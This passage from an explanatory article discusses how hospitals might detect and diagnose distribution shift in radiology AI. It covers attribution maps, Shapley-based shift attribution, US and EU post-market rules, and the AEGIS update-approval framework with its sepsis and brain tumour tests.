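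The method also can't separate acquisition shift from population shift, so a hospital that gets a "covariate" alarm doesn't know whether to call the scanner's engineer or check whether its referrals have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test attributions, so their study can't show whether adding them would help.

### Looking for a cause after an alarm

An explanation is more useful at this stage because it can suggest a cause. In the invented hospital, the staff could divide the 200 new scans by machine. Suppose the share of attribution outside the lungs is still 0.12 for the two-thirds from the old machine, but 0.18 for the third from the new one. The staff then open the new machine's maps with the highest shares and find a bright patch on a side marker that the old machine didn't use.

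The hospital can now edit the image to test whether the model's score depends on the marker, and it can ask radiologists to label scans from the new machine first. Even if the score does depend on the marker, the hospital needs those labels to find out whether patients are getting worse diagnoses.

After an alarm, reviewers should compare the model's attribution maps with its own earlier ones, since normal maps vary greatly between models. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found that maps from transformer-based models often highlighted the image border, while convolutional networks placed less than 4% of their attribution there. Someone who first looked at the maps after an alarm might blame a new scanner for a bright border that had always been there.

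The benchmark also tested how much explanation maps change when a little random noise is added to the image. For most models, the maps before and after had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.98, but for MedSigLIP-448 it was 0.59. With a model like that, a slightly noisier scanner could change the maps across the whole image and leave the hospital with no clear cause to investigate.

Another way to look for a cause is to apply Shapley values to the shift itself instead of to pixels. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a method that divides a change in a model's average prediction among measurable properties of the data. In radiology, these could be the scanner mix and patients' ages. Suppose the average predicted risk rises from 10% to 16%, and an analyst estimates that changing only the scanner mix would have raised it to 14%, and changing only the ages to 11%. The scanner mix adds 4 percentage points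 if it changes first and 5 if it changes second, so its contribution is the average, 4.5 points. Age contributes the other 1.5.

These figures are easier to act on than a heat map, and they can account for a diffuse change that no heat map would show. But the analyst has to list the right property and estimate what the predictions would have been if only that property had changed. If the new scanner is in the geriatric ward, for example, its effect can be hard to separate from that of patient age.

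### Current practice and rules

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (May 2026) says that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. It proposes a monitor that estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses software for detecting brain bleeds as an example.

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that in 2026 the UK, the EU and the US each moved more of their oversight of medical AI to the period after approval, when systems are in real-world use.

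A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes how the manufacturer may modify a model, how it will test each modification and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025.

The FDA's system for reporting harm is not well suited to detecting drift, because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event and nobody has to report it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026) cites a review of 943 reports about 823 AI devices, which found the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety.

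The European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products once they are on the market. Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes the manufacturer has documented in advance don't require a new conformity assessment, which is similar to the American plans.

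The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme recognises facilities that use AI and meet its criteria, which include monitoring the safety and effectiveness of their algorithms and taking part in Assess-AI, a registry of how AI performs in practice.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that the American and European rules leave manufacturers to decide which measurements and thresholds should trigger action. Their framework, AEGIS, is meant to fill this gap. According to Newsbeast, it appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. At each update, AEGIS approves the new version of a model, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review, or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use. The most serious result is a rejection together with an alarm, because the current model may be failing and no replacement is ready.

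The researchers first tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records. The drift score is the fraction of the model's 202 input features whose distribution has changed significantly, according to K-S tests with a Bonferroni correction. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift and leads to conditional approval, while a score above 0.90 counts as major drift and triggers the alarm. The preprint's rules leave a gap between these ranges, so a score of 0.80 would lead to neither conditional approval nor an alarm, even though four in five features had changed.

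Over 11 simulated updates, AEGIS approved eight versions, approved one with conditions, sent one for review and rejected one, whose sensitivity had fallen to 0.43, below the minimum of 0.65. It also raised two alarms. Afdideh and colleagues say that AEGIS consistently detected drift before performance visibly declined. For the sepsis model, the evidence for this is one simulated sequence, and they present the work as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds.

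The second test of AEGIS is closer to radiology, using a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI. Here AEGIS detects drift by comparing performance. That requires correct outlines for the new scans, so this version doesn't solve the problem of missing labels.

In the sepsis test of AEGIS, the researchers used SHAP explanations to measure how much the model's predictions depended on a few features. The result contributes to a trustworthiness score, which can lead to conditional approval but does not affect the drift score.

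None of these rules and programmes calls for using explanations to detect shift, and neither does AEGIS. A hospital can also monitor attributions, but it would have to set its own alarm thresholds, with almost no published results from real scanners to base them on.
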